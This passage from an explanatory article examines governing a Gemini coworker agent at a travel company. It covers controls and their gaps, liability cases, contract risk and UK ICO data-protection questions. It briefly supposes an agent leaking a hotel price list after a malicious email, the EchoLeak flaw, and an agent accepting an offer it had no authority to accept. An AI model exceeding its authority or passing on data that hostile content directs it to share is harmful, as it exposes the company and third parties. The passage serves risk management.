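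| A list of approved mail domains | Mail to unknown addresses | The wrong file going to an approved hotel | Narrows the search for recipients |
| Approval before sending | A harmful email, if the reviewer notices the problem | Anything the reviewer misses | Shows who approved it |
| Agent Gateway | Connections to unapproved services | Misuse of an approved service | Traces a request to its destination |
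| Spend cap | A very expensive job | A cheap but harmful action | Gives a rough date for unusual activity |
| Audit trail | Nothing directly | The action itself | Shows what the agent did and when |

A spend cap pauses a project's agents only when spending reaches a limit, so it won't stop a harmful action that costs little. If an agent sent a hotel the company's maximum room price, the tokens might cost only a few cents, and the agents would keep running.

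Suspending the agent's account would be a better way to stop it. Because the agent has a separate identity, an administrator can shut out the contracts agent without locking the lawyer out of their own mail. But the administrator first has to find out that something is wrong, and can't recall an email that has reached another company.

Approval is the strongest control in theory, but it depends on the reviewer's attention. If the contracts agent drafts 80 emails a day and one in 500 is harmful, the reviewer will see a harmful one about every six working days, after approving roughly 500 good ones, and few people would still be reading closely by then. The company would do better to require approval only when an email goes to a new address, has an attachment or mentions a price, and let the agent send routine reminders by itself. That would leave the reviewer perhaps ten emails a day, but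 a harmful email that looked routine could be sent without review.

Logs matter most when the other controls have failed. After a leak, the company could check them to see which hotels received the price list and whether the same email had reached its other 29 coworker agents, and then warn only the people affected. Logs can also shorten an incident, but only if somebody reads them or sets up an alert. The Philadelphia police complained about a two-month delay, and even a complete log would not have shortened it if nobody had opened the log.

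### The company and the vendor

A coworker agent can have a name, an email address and a place in the directory, but it is not a legal person, so it can't own money, sign a contract for itself or pay damages. When it causes harm, the people affected need a person or an organisation to hold responsible, usually the company that deployed the agent.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the travel company would be unwise to argue that its agent is a separate entity because it has a mailbox.

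A California statute bars a similar defence. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both vendors and their customers, who can still argue that something else caused the damage or that nobody could have foreseen it.

Because the agent has its own email address, it might commit the company to a contract. Suppose a hotel offers 40 rooms at €120 a night and the contracts agent replies, "Agreed." The hotel could argue that it had good reason to think the company had accepted, because the message came from the company's domain and the same address had handled its contracts for months. Many US states have laws under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Elsewhere the result is less certain. In *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data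 Protection Implications*, A&O Shearman expects agents to raise questions of contract law and liability as well as data protection. The travel company can easily avoid most of the dispute by adding a line to each message that says the agent can't accept offers and names the buyer who can.

Google remains responsible for flaws in its own product. Only the vendor can repair a flaw like EchoLeak, which could harm even a customer who configured everything correctly. But whether the customer gets its money back depends largely on the contract. Cloud contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at the fees paid over some period. If the travel company had paid €60,000 in the past year and lost €200,000 through a flaw, a cap at that year's fees would leave it with at least €140,000 of the loss. It would still have to deal with the hotels and its own customers, who have no contract with Google.

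The causes often overlap. A malicious email may have started the leak, Google's filter may have missed the email, and the company may have shared the negotiation notes too widely. A court could divide the blame, but it would need evidence of each step, so Google and the company both have reason to keep good logs.

### Data protection and the ICO's questions

UK data protection law, like the EU's, distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal information, and a processor, which handles it for the controller. For a coworker agent, the travel company would normally be the controller and Google the processor. The roles are harder to separate if Google decides what the agent remembers and for how long, or if a job runs on another company's model.

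A controller must generally report a personal data breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The controller can't wait until it and Google agree on who was at fault.

On 8 October, the same day as Google's launch, the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents, with responses due by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the 37-page document creates no binding rules, but that the responses will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted by Stan).

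In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests for evidence in the call, under six themes. Transparency has the most, with eight. The last column of the table applies each theme to the travel company.

| Theme | One thing the ICO asks about | A question for the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Data security | Logs that record the agent's identity and reveal tampering | Could an administrator alter the record of who received the Lisbon contract? |
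| Transparency | Summaries of what an agent did and with whose data | Can the lawyer see that the agent read a guest's complaint? |
| Accountability | What developers should tell customers about each company's role | Who decides how long the agent keeps its memories? |
| Automated decisions | How logs support decisions made in several stages | At which step did an agent reject a guest's refund? |
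| Fairness and purpose limitation | Real examples of checks on whether a new use is compatible with the old one | May the agent use guests' complaints to negotiate a lower price? |
| Lawful processing | How companies justify training the models that coordinate agents | Does anyone train a model on the company's mail? |

The ICO also wants to know how companies keep one user's data separate from another's. This is difficult with a shared coworker agent, which is meant to pass information between colleagues. In its privacy guide for Gemini in Workspace, Google promises not to share a user's prompt or Gemini's response with other users. That promise suits an assistant with one user but not an agent in a group chat, where everyone can see the question and the answer, so Google will need a different one for coworker agents. Google also promises in the guide not to train models on customers' content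 without permission, which would be easier to apply to a shared agent.

UK law also requires personal information to be relevant and limited to what is necessary. NAVEX, a company that sells compliance software, quotes the ICO as saying organisations must "have a clear purpose" for the information an agent uses. "Help with contracts" is reasonably clear, but the purpose of a general agent that accepts any objective is much harder to define in advance. A coworker agent with one standing role therefore has a legal advantage as well as a security one, as long as the team doesn't keep giving it new kinds of work.

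Decisions about individuals need more care than decisions about hotels. If the travel company created a coworker agent to approve or refuse refunds, a guest might never know that software had made the decision. In its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO asked organisations to consider how to tell people about automation, let them contest a decision and allow a human to intervene meaningfully. Approving 200 refusals an hour without opening the files would hardly be meaningful intervention. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU's data protection supervisor has also warned of errors passing through several decisions before anyone spots them. For example, one wrong note about a guest could affect every later claim.

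The ICO concedes that "policy alone can't address many of the challenges". Its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on agents in advertising, still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. A British company that gets the Gemini agent this winter will have to apply the existing law without that guidance.

A hotel's former sales manager could ask the travel company for a copy of everything it holds about them, as UK law allows. The company can search the contracts in Drive and the agent's mailbox. But the agent's memory may also contain a note that this manager gives bigger discounts at the end of the month. The company needs a way to find that note, show it to the manager and erase it if the manager has a right to have it erased.
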